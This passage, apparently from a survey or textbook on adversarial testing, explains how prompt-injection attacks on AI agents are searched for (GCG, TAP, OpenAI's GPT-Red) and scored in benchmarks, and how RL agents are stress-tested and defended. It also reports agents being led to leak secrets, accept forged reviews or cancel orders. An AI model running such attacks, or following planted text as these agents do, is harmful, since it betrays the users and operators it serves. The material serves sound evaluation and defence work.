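The planted email really exists, so this attack works through the agent's surroundings and leaves its "sensors" accurate. Text also has no natural equivalent of the budget $\epsilon$. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a thousand added words may do nothing. A claim instead has to specify where the attacker can write, how much, how often, and what the attacker learns after each attempt. For example:

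> *Asked to summarise an inbox, this assistant sends no message to anyone outside the user's contact list in at least 99% of inboxes. The limit holds even if an attacker writes the body of one email in each inbox, up to 2,000 characters, and can try 15 versions, reading the assistant's reply after each.*

### Searching for words that work

A white-box attacker can try to use gradients here too. The model represents each token as a vector, so the attacker can compute how the loss changes as that vector moves. The loss is usually the negative log-probability of a reply that the attacker wants. If $g_i$ is the gradient at position $i$, replacing token $u$ with token $v$ gives

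$$\text{estimated change in loss} = g_i \cdot (e_v - e_u),$$

where $e_u$ and $e_v$ are the two tokens' vectors.

An attacker can change a pixel by a small enough step for this straight-line estimate to be accurate. Tokens have no intermediate values, so the attacker has to move the whole distance from one token's vector to another's. Suppose each vector is a single number $z$, the loss is $-z + 2z^2$, the present token is at 0 and the only alternatives are at 1 and $-1$. The gradient at 0 is $-1$, so the estimated change in loss from moving to 1 is $-1$, but the actual change is $+1$. A step to 0.25 would lower the loss, but the attacker can't take it because no token has that value.

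Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known method of this kind, uses the gradient only to shortlist token substitutions. It estimates the effect of many substitutions, runs the model on the promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats. With 20 changeable positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million single substitutions, so even a rough ranking saves a lot of computation. But each round still tests only a small fraction of them, and the best single substitution may not lead to a successful attack.

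Text causes two further problems. The tokens GCG chooses may change when they are converted to text and tokenised again, so Hofer and colleagues reject any substitution that doesn't survive the conversion. The attacker also needs a target output to optimise for. Aiming for the exact tool call worked less well than aiming for a sentence in which the agent agrees to act, but an agent that agrees may still make the wrong call.

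The alternative is to let another language model write the attack. In tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), the search runs as follows:

1. An attacker model writes several versions of the planted text.
2. The program discards versions that have drifted away from the attacker's goal and runs the agent on the others.
3. A judge model scores each response from 1 to 10, giving credit for partial progress.
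4. The attacker model receives the scores, the agent's replies and its tool calls, and writes new versions of the most promising texts.

The partial scores guide the search in the same way as a margin in signal temporal logic.

Hofer and colleagues compared TAP and GCG on 80 pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1%, even though GCG could use the model's gradients. They attribute the gap to GCG's search being unstable at feasible amounts of compute. TAP used the much larger GPT-5 as its attacker model, so the result compares two practical procedures and doesn't show that gradients are useless.

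TAP succeeded against GPT-5 in about 5% of attempts, and in 30% of cases when it had four attempts. At 5% per attempt, four attempts would succeed in at most 20% of cases, so the two figures are evidently based on different definitions of success. GCG could attack GPT-5 only with texts optimised on small open models, and those did not transfer.

Attackers now mostly use a language model to search for attack text, because this doesn't require the target model's weights, which the developers of the strongest models keep secret. The attacker model can also use the agent's replies to guide its search. Attackers don't need to know the user's exact request, since texts that TAP or GCG optimised over a set of tasks also worked on new tasks. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger attacker models wrote better attacks, but some safety-trained models refused to write any.

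Developers have started to train models to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained by self-play against defender models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), it succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in a small share of them. OpenAI also tested it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut a price to $0.50, list an expensive item at the same price and cancel another customer's order.

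### AgentDojo's separate scores

AgentDojo's design has become common in later tests. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. The workspace, for instance, has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which give $40 \times 6 = 240$ cases. Because the 629 cases reuse the same 27 goals, they provide much less independent evidence than 629 unrelated tests would.

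The benchmark has three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which it carries out the attacker's goal. An agent may complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal, so the last two scores need not add up to 100%.

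The separate scores show when an agent is safe only because it does nothing useful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, reproduced a defence called CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks may require the agent to follow outside instructions. None of the 560 attacks succeeded, but even when it was not under attack, the agent completed none of the 60 tasks.

A low attack success rate can also reflect the agent's incompetence. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after accepting it. To check for this, a tester can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent completes the goal only 40% of the time when asked directly, an attack success rate of 20% is much worse than it appears.

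The models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Some recent agents have not improved much on this:

| Agent | Useful work | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded agent in *JANUS* | 68.0% (no attack) | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-8B in *AgentSafeEvo* | 53.6% (under attack) | 22.2% |

The first row comes from *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) and the second from *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The GPT-5 result suggests that the strongest models do better, and OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A saturated test can no longer distinguish between strong models, and a model may pass it because its attacks are old.

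### Attacks written during the test

*Adaptive Adversaries* uses an attacker model to write new attacks instead of taking them from a list. In each of its 21 scenarios, the agent has a job, such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls one part of its input. A battle lasts up to 15 rounds. In each round, the attacker reads the agent's earlier replies and writes a new input, but the agent has no memory of earlier rounds.

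Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. They ran five battles for each of the nine attacker-defender pairings in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945. The table gives the share of battles the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
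| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

After only one round of testing, all three models would have seemed almost perfectly safe. The success rates were still rising at round 15, so the last row does not show their upper limit.

In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could read their earlier attempts and the agent's responses, and none of 36 when they could not. Both groups had 15 attempts per battle. Attacking without that history is similar to using a long list of attacks written without seeing how this agent responds.

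The results also depended on which model attacked. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Testing with GPT-5.4 alone would have made every defender look much safer.

Which model is safer also depends on the task, and the overall rates hide this. In a larger repeat of two scenarios, Opus revealed another user's secret in 30 of 60 battles, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. Gemini accepted a conference paper based on forged reviewer scores in 26 of 60 battles, compared with none for Opus and 1 for GPT-5.4.

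Some of these successes are more harmful than others. The agents had no working tools and only wrote down their decisions, so no money moved and no data left the system. Of the 108 successes, 30 came from a scenario that counts any drafted reply containing a certain referral code as a success, even a reply to the attacker. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. A wider search of the output for protected text raises the number of successes from 25 to 48 against Opus but only from 30 to 34 against GPT-5.4, which makes GPT-5.4 the safer of the two.

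### What a fixed list misses

Jain and colleagues also measured how well successful attacks work when reused as a fixed list. They saved the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them three times against each model. The attacks succeeded again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. A model can therefore look safe if it is tested only with attacks that defeated a different model. Even against the same model, a third of the replays failed, so testers should run each attack several times.

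As with the Hopper controllers, attacks transferred better in one direction than the other. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

Tests with a hostile user show a similar gap between single messages and whole conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), attackers' success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from a few percent for single messages to nearly 25% over several turns. But Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better over several turns than on single messages. Remembering earlier attempts may help an agent recognise an attack. In one experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries*, giving the defending agent a memory of earlier rounds reduced the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%.

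Resisting every attack on a long list may also show only that a model can resist one attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may contain one attack repeated thousands of times.

### Five points of entry

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Risky-Bench*, ask how much an agent's safety depends on where the hostile text enters. Their agents order food, arrange in-store services and book travel in a simulator. The benchmark has 50 tasks for each combination of these three domains and five points of entry, 750 in total:

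| Point of entry | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|
| User instruction | The request itself, often by adding a false claim that makes it seem legitimate |
| Environment | Outside content that the agent reads, such as a product description |
| Memory | The agent's records of earlier interactions |
| Tool feedback | Results from internal tools that the agent treats as reliable |
| Codebase | The developer's standing instructions to the agent |

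An attack succeeds if the agent breaks the task's safety rule, for example by paying from someone else's account. GPT-4.1 classified each run, and two people checked its labels and corrected fewer than 5% of them.

Overall attack success for the seven agents ranged from 25% to 60%. These averages weight each point of entry equally, although the attackers have very different powers. Anyone who can rewrite the developer's instructions, for example, already controls much of the system. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of environment cases, 15% of user cases, and 60%, 80% and 85% of cases at the other three points of entry. Its average is 50%, but for a shop worried only about hostile product descriptions, the relevant figure is the 10% for environment cases.

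In the food-delivery tasks, attacks through user instructions succeeded 20.3% of the time on average, and attacks through the environment 11.1%. Adding the safety rules to the agent's instructions reduced these rates to 4.6% and 4.4%. With the same rules added, attacks through tool feedback still succeeded 45.3% of the time, and attacks through the codebase 43.4%. The agents seem to trust internal messages, so a safety claim should specify which internal channels an attacker can write to.

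Letting a model reason at length before acting made codebase attacks more successful for all four models tested, in all three domains, by up to 42 percentage points. Under hostile user instructions, the effect varied by model. Kimi-K2 became safer and Qwen-Plus became less safe.

Risky-Bench fixes its attacks before the agent runs, so the lower figures may rise against an attacker who adapts. Each agent also faced only 50 tasks for each combination of domain and point of entry. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had 8 failures in 50 tasks (16%) under environment attacks in the in-store domain, which is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 29%.

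### Figures from developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model. Some cards now include the success rate of prompt injections, but the figure means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If an attack has a probability $p = 0.01$ of succeeding on each of $n = 100$ independent attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once is $1 - (1 - p)^n = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The table compares this formula with results from Anthropic's cards for models without added safeguards.

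| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's indirect injection test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's indirect injection test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

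Gray Swan is a security firm that designs such tests. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The last two rows come from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes the card. The older rows come from different tests, so the table doesn't measure progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.

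Here too, an attack's success depends on where it enters. With the same 200 attempts, the attack on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, its success rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

On the test used for Opus 5, 20.0% of attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% of those against Meta's Muse Spark succeeded within 15 attempts. Anthropic published this comparison in its own card, so it isn't an independent ranking. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the test had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios after duplicates were removed.

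That list of attacks is still fixed, and its attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 0.5% of single attempts. VentureBeat reports that Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan, succeeded against the same model in 7.03% of single attempts in coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards. The tasks differed, so adaptation may not explain all of the fourteenfold gap between 0.5% and 7.03%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. These tests included Anthropic's added safeguards. Without them, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, zero failures would be consistent with up to about 2.3% of such scenarios being vulnerable.

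OpenAI's figures come from its own tests and count single attempts. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two other versions of the model, Terra and Luna. The 3.77% is not comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because attackers had 15 attempts in the Opus 5 test. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports a newer OpenAI result that implies about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol.

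GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time. But OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so this figure measures resistance to an attacker the model was trained against. A new attacker may still succeed, as one did against the retrained KataGo.

### Why the attempts are not independent

In every row of the table, the formula gives a higher figure than the test. One reason is that some scenarios are much harder for the attacker than others. Suppose half the scenarios are immune and each attempt in the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of scenarios, not the 63% the formula gives. If the attack always succeeds in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest, the rate stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. As long as the attacker learns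 nothing between attempts, differences between scenarios can only lower the success rate over repeated attempts.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed more often than independent attempts would. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers succeeded in the first round of 0.32% of all battles. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would produce at least one success 4.7% of the time, but the attackers won 11.4% of battles. A tester therefore can't calculate the risk from many attempts using the success rate for one, and has to run as many attempts as the safety claim allows an attacker.

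The same planted text may also reach many agents. If the text has a 1% chance of hijacking each of 100 agents, it hijacks one on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the agents are identical and do similar work, 99 out of 100 such texts might hijack none of them and the remaining one might hijack all 100.

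## Running the test and reporting it

The same sequence of steps works for a simulated car, a robot arm and a software agent. The tester defines the claim to be tested, measures the undisturbed agent, tries random noise, tailors attackers to the agent, varies the attack budget and reports the worst results. For a software agent, the budget is a number of characters or attempts, and harmless text of the same length can replace the random noise.

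### The claim and the undisturbed agent

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives advice on testing defences of image classifiers, and most of it also applies to agents. It begins with the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without limits on these, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. The tester must also stay within the limits. An attack that shifts a Car-Run reading by 0.06 doesn't refute a claim about shifts of up to 0.05, although the developers would want to know about it.

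The usual mistake at this stage is settling the details after seeing results. A tester who tries several cost rules, episode lengths and budgets may well find a combination that the agent passes. The sign of this mistake is a mismatch between the test and the claim, such as testing in normalised units when the claim is in raw ones. To prevent this, the tester can write down the cost rule, the budget, the number of episodes and how to treat episodes that end early before running the first attack.

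An agent may also fail to meet the claim without any attack. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents in three simulated tasks, for 10,000 undisturbed episodes each. They counted an episode as a failure if the agent did not complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeded 100. Only two agents had a failure rate reliably below 5%. None of the six agents trained for reward alone met that threshold, and neither did four of the six trained with a cost limit.

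If a results table has no column for the undisturbed agent, readers can't separate the attack's damage from failures that would have happened anyway. On a physical robot, the undisturbed agent's behaviour can drift during a day of testing. Fan and colleagues ended every session with attack-free runs, which makes comparisons within a session more reliable than comparisons across days. They did not alternate attack-free and attacked runs, so a gradual change within a session, such as a battery running down, could still have affected the results.

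### Random noise at the same budget

Comparing an attack with random noise takes little compute and shows whether the gradient search achieves anything. For a fair comparison, the noise must be as large as the attack. A sign step moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$, while uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has a typical size of $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or about $0.58\,\epsilon$. Fan and colleagues therefore also tested noise that shifts each coordinate by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. For a printed patch, the equivalent control is a harmless picture of the same size.

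An attack is weak if noise does as much damage. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) treats failures found only by random search as a sign that the attack needs improvement. The tester still has to report what the noise did, because a limit has failed whether noise or an attack broke it.

The opposite error is to test only with random noise. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

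### Attackers fitted to this agent

The tester next runs gradient attacks from several starting points, then learned attackers. Carlini and colleagues warn against using the attacks' default settings, because researchers chose those settings for earlier defences. The agent must also be in its final form. *UACER* (2025), a study of robust training, freezes the finished agent and trains a new adversary against it for the final test. A test that uses only the attackers from training omits this step.

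To measure how much the settings matter, Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, against six agents, each trained with a different defence. For each agent they listed the strongest 5% of combinations, about 22, and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 with four combinations in common would score $4/40 = 0.1$. The similarities were low, so a tester who reuses the best settings from another agent will probably miss the strongest attack.

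For their full test, they trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, using three random seeds for each of 776 combinations of settings. The table gives the costs from Andam and colleagues' companion paper and shows how often each attack did the most damage to the six agents on three simulated robots.

| Attack | Settings | Attackers | CPU-hours per agent | Strongest attack, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
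| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 | 10 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 | 7 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 | 1 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 | 18 |

Robust Sarsa, which does not plan ahead, was the strongest attack more often than any other and used an eighth of the computation. On the undefended agents of Sun and colleagues, both SA-RL and PA-AD had always beaten it. A tester therefore shouldn't drop an older attack just because a newer one did better on different agents. One Walker2d agent, trained against PA-AD, earned a reward of 5,781 without an attack, 4,701 under the strongest SA-RL attacker, and 1,624 under Robust Sarsa.

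The most striking result was on HalfCheetah, for an agent trained with WocaR-RL, a method in which an extra network estimates the agent's worst-case return. This agent had the highest undisturbed reward of the six, 5,666, but the strongest SA-RL attacker reduced it to −89. The result doesn't fairly represent the published method, because Andam and colleagues left out WocaR-RL's usual penalty on sensitivity, which is similar to SA-PPO's. In the companion paper, an agent trained with both the worst-case estimate and the penalty earned 4,786 undisturbed and 4,397 under the strongest attacker.

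Testing all six agents on one robot took about 8,292 CPU-hours, or 36 CPU-minutes per attacker. A 64-core server could test one agent in about a day. But these agents had very small networks, and testing a robot run by a large model would take far more computing time.

Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200 attackers. If 1% of settings produce a devastating attacker, 30 random choices miss all of them 74% of the time, and 200 miss them 13% of the time. Andam and colleagues also tried random samples of up to 56 settings for Robust Sarsa. These never beat the full grid, though larger samples came closer. A tester with little computing power can start with a random sample, but has to report how many settings it covered.

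A programming error can weaken an attack too. Andam and colleagues found a fault in the noisy gradient search, which MAD also uses, in widely copied code for training agents. With very small steps, the faulty search behaved almost like plain gradient ascent, which can't leave the clean input. In an attack, this fault would make almost any agent look robust. To catch such faults, the tester can first run the attack on a similar agent without a defence. If that agent seems robust, the attack probably doesn't work.

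### Increasing the budget

An attacker with a budget of 0.10 can make every change allowed by a budget of 0.05, so the greatest possible damage can't fall as the budget grows. If the measured damage falls by more than chance would explain, either the search for attacks got worse or the measure of damage is faulty. If the search is the problem, the tester can reuse the best attacker found at the smaller budget when testing the larger one.

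*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes a defence for an image classifier. The defence's developers had published a figure in which every plot showed this warning sign, with a larger budget sometimes lowering the attack's success rate. A new attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.25, then produced the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. On HalfCheetah, an agent trained with the Radial defence earned 4,054 without an attack and between 4,028 and 4,036 under Robust Sarsa at budgets of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.15. Either the agent resists these changes or Robust Sarsa can't find the harmful ones. SA-RL and PA-AD did no more damage at the largest budget, which is some evidence that the agent is robust. The tester can also keep raising the budget until the agent fails. Once the budget is large enough for the attacker to show the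 agent anything, the attack should be able to ruin its performance, so an attack that still has no effect is broken.

Testing several budgets also shows how much margin the agent has. Fan and colleagues attacked Car-Run agents trained with FOCOPS, one of the constrained methods that Liu and colleagues had tested. These agents, which drive relatively slowly, had no safety cost at budgets up to 0.10 but a safety cost of 29 to 68 at 0.20.

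### Reporting the worst attackers

After testing many attackers, the tester has one average return for each. Sort these from lowest to highest as $R_{(1)} \le R_{(2)} \le \dots \le R_{(n)}$. The minimum is $R_{(1)}$. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of attackers:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{(i)}, \qquad k = \alpha n .$$

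For safety cost, the worst attackers are those with the highest values, so the tester reports the maximum and averages from the top.

Suppose ten attackers leave agent A with nine returns of 1,000 and one of 50, and leave agent B with ten returns of 800.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 905 | 800 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 810 | 800 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 525 | 800 |
| Minimum | 50 | 800 |

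A ranks higher by the mean and B by the minimum. The order changes when CVaR covers fewer than five attackers. Andam and colleagues found the same problem in practice. In their test against 432 PA-AD attackers, an agent that failed catastrophically under some of them still ranked first by both mean and median.

A single attacker can refute the Car-Run claim, so the maximum cost is the right measure for testing it. CVaR is better for comparing agents because it depends less on one extreme result, but it also depends on which attackers the tester included. If 90 more attackers all leave agent A with a return of 1,000, its CVaR for the worst 10% rises from 50 to 905, although the agent is no safer.

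An extreme result can also be partly luck. Suppose 100 attackers all cause a true average cost of 4, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will be around 6.5, which makes the agent appear to exceed a limit of 5. The tester should therefore select the strongest attacker on one set of episodes and measure it on another.

The score for each attacker can also hide rare episodes with many violations. Andam and colleagues ran every attacker for 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. If an attack causes 300 violations in 20% of episodes and none in the rest, the interquartile mean of the cost is 0, while the ordinary mean is 60. The ordinary mean is needed to support claims about expected cost, and the share of episodes with a violation is needed for claims about single episodes.

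Other testers can recalculate such figures if the report includes the raw results. Andam and colleagues released advrl, a software library that saves the attack's settings, the random seeds and the reward of every episode. A safety tester would also have to save each episode's cost and length.

### Episodes that end early

An attack that crashes the agent sooner can produce a lower total cost, as the attack of Fan and colleagues did in Drone-Circle. Between budgets of 0.01 and 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. But the total cost fell at the largest budgets, so the attack would have seemed weaker there if judged by totals alone.

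Two invented episodes with similar costs per step show how much depends on the counting rule. Each could have lasted 300 steps.

| | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Steps flown | 295 | 100 |
| Steps with a violation | 27 | 26 |
| Violations per step flown | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Violations, counting missing steps | 32 | 226 |

The cost per step is not enough either, because a drone that crashes within ten steps without leaving its strip has a cost of zero. In the version of MetaDrive that Fan and colleagues used, only speeding adds to the cost. A collision ends the episode but adds no cost, so an agent can crash in every episode and still get a perfect safety cost score. Fan and colleagues therefore recorded collisions and road departures separately. Counting every step missed after an early ending as a violation avoids the problem but weights early crashes very heavily, so the report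 needs to show the total, the rate per step and the share of early endings together.

An attack can also seem to improve safety by making the agent useless. GS and colleagues added random noise to the observations of a simulated car, with a standard noise level of 0.05 relative to each reading's range. The share of episodes that exceeded the cost limit fell from 19.5% to 14.6%, but the share in which the car failed its task rose from 0% to 70.1%. Their combined failure rate, which counts episodes with either failure, rose from 19.5% to 74.5%. A buyer can use the combined rate to spot agents that are safe only because they achieve nothing. A report that makes a safety claim has to give the two rates separately, because most of the failures in the combined rate didn't exceed the cost limit.

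### What zero violations can support

After $n$ independent episodes without a violation, the 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the probability of one is an approximation. The exact bound is the probability $p$ for which $(1-p)^n$ is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 50 episodes without a violation, the bound is 5.8%. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the calculation to tests with violations. One violation in 50 episodes gives an upper bound of 9.1%.

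This bound limits expected cost only loosely. An episode in Car-Run can cost up to 300, so a violation probability of 5.8% still allows an expected cost of 17.4. To support an expected-cost limit of 5 this way, the tester needs to bound the violation probability at $5/300$, or 1.7%, which takes 179 episodes without a violation.

GS and colleagues bound average rewards with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the sample mean and the range of possible totals. The bound can be very loose. One of their agents had a mean reward of 26 over 10,000 episodes, but the guaranteed lower bound was −274. For 50 Car-Run episodes without a violation, the inequality would guarantee only that the expected cost is below 52.

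All these bounds assume independent episodes, so the tester has to draw a new starting state and new noise each time. If a deterministic simulator runs each of ten starting states five times, the 50 episodes contain only ten different results, and the bound rises from 5.8% to 26%. The attacker must also stay fixed while the tester counts violations. When several attackers each produce no violations, bounds that hold for all of them at once require a stricter calculation. Dividing the 5% risk of error equally among ten attackers, with 50 episodes each, gives a bound of 10.1% for each attacker.

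The bound covers one agent, one attack, one budget and one distribution of starting states, so it does not apply to untested attacks. For example, the FOCOPS agents in Car-Run had zero cost under the attack of Fan and colleagues at a budget of 0.10, even when that attack used the agents' own gradients. At half that budget, the maximum-cost attack of Liu and colleagues had raised the cost of agents trained with the same method to 27. The agents and the cost rules may have differed, but running more episodes of the first attack would not have shown the effect of the second.

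### A checklist for reading a test report

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the test use the claim's cost rule, budget, units and attacker? | It tests a different claim |
| Does it include the same agent without an attack? | Some of the damage may have other causes |
| Does the attack do more damage than noise at the full budget? | The search is probably weak |
| Did the testers tune several kinds of attack to the finished agent, and list the settings they tried? | Stronger attackers may be easy to find |
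| Does the same code succeed against an undefended agent? | A programming error could explain the result |
| Does the damage grow with the budget, up to a point where the agent fails? | The attack or the measure may be faulty |
| Does the report give the worst attacker's result on new episodes? | An average may hide a failure, or luck may exaggerate one |
| Does it list safety cost, cost per step and early endings separately from reward? | A crash or an idle agent may look safe |
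| Does it give the number of independent episodes and a confidence bound? | Zero violations may mean very little |
| Does the conclusion stay within the attacks, budgets and starting states of the test? | The claim goes further than the evidence |

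## Testing defended agents and proofs of safety

Developers who find that an attack breaks their agent can retrain it, add a filter, or try to prove that no attack within a stated budget will work. Each defence relies on an assumption, so testers have to look for an attack that violates it.

| Defence | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | Trains the policy to act almost the same on nearby observations | The undisturbed agent is safe, and small changes of action are harmless |
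| Adversarial training | Trains the agent on attacked episodes | Later attacks are no stronger than the one used in training |
| Worst-case return estimate | Trains the policy to do well on an estimate of its return under attack | The estimate is accurate |
| Action filter | Replaces unsafe commands after the policy has chosen them | The filter's own readings are correct |
| Certificate | Proves that no change within a budget alters a stated output | The budget covers the real changes, and the stated output settles whether the agent is safe |

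### Defences built into training

The smoothness penalty that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, which later papers call SA-Reg, adds this term to the training loss for each state:

$$\max_{\lVert\tilde{s}-s\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two action distributions are. Suppose a car at distance $y$ from the centre line steers with the command $-2y$. A reading that is wrong by 0.05 changes the command by 0.1. If the penalty reduces the factor from 2 to 1, the attacker has half as much effect, but the car also corrects a real drift half as strongly.

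The penalty needs a search for the nearby observation that changes the action most. Liu and colleagues tried MAD, the maximum-cost attack and the maximum-reward attack as searches. Training with the maximum-reward attack failed in three of their six tasks, leaving agents that earned little or almost nothing. They explain that this attack finds observations that make the agent earn more, and the penalty then teaches the agent to respond to them with the less rewarding action it takes in the true state.

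In adversarial training, the agent trains on observations that an attack has altered. It updates its policy on the resulting rewards and costs, then retrains the critics that the next round of attacks will use. Liu and colleagues increase the attack budget gradually, because a strong attacker at the start can keep the agent from exploring. Other methods alternate between training the agent and training a separate attacker policy, such as SA-RL or PA-AD. Andam and colleagues estimate that adding a second learner, as in SA-RL, roughly doubles the computation.

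An agent may learn to resist only the attack it was trained against. On Car-Run, training with random noise reduced the mean cost under noise from 16.7 to 1.0, but the cost under the maximum-cost attack stayed at 184.

WocaR-RL doesn't attack the agent during training. It trains a critic $\underline{Q}$ to estimate the return if the attack never stops, using the target

$$y = r + \gamma\,\min_{\hat{a}\in\mathcal{A}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',\hat{a}),$$

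where $\mathcal{A}(s')$ contains every action that a permitted false observation could cause in the next state $s'$. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value. A safety version would charge costs and replace the minimum with a maximum. In the earlier example with states A and B, such a critic would recognise that B is dangerous even though an undisturbed agent always takes the safe exit.

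Advis, short for adversarial importance sampling, does without the extra network. Andam and colleagues reuse ordinary training episodes and weight each one by how much more or less likely its actions would be under attack:

$$\rho = \prod_k \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

Suppose an agent takes a good action, worth 10, in 90% of one-step episodes and a bad action, worth 0, in the rest. An attacker could reduce the 90% to 60%, so each good episode gets a weight of $0.6/0.9$. Nine of ten typical episodes are good, so the weighted average return is $9\times(0.6/0.9)\times 10/10 = 6$, which is the correct return under attack.

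Long episodes make the weights unstable. After 300 steps, the weight is about 0.05 if every ratio is 1% below 1, and about 20 if every ratio is 1% above 1. A few episodes can therefore dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues counter this by estimating returns over short windows, capping extreme weights and increasing the budget slowly, though short windows also limit how far ahead they can estimate returns.

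The worst-case policy $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is an approximation. It gives better-than-average actions the lowest probability that bounds on the network's output allow, and the other actions the highest, but there may be no single false observation that produces all these probabilities at once. Andam and colleagues report that Advis keeps more reward under attack than earlier defences. Like WocaR-RL, Advis estimates reward, not safety cost.

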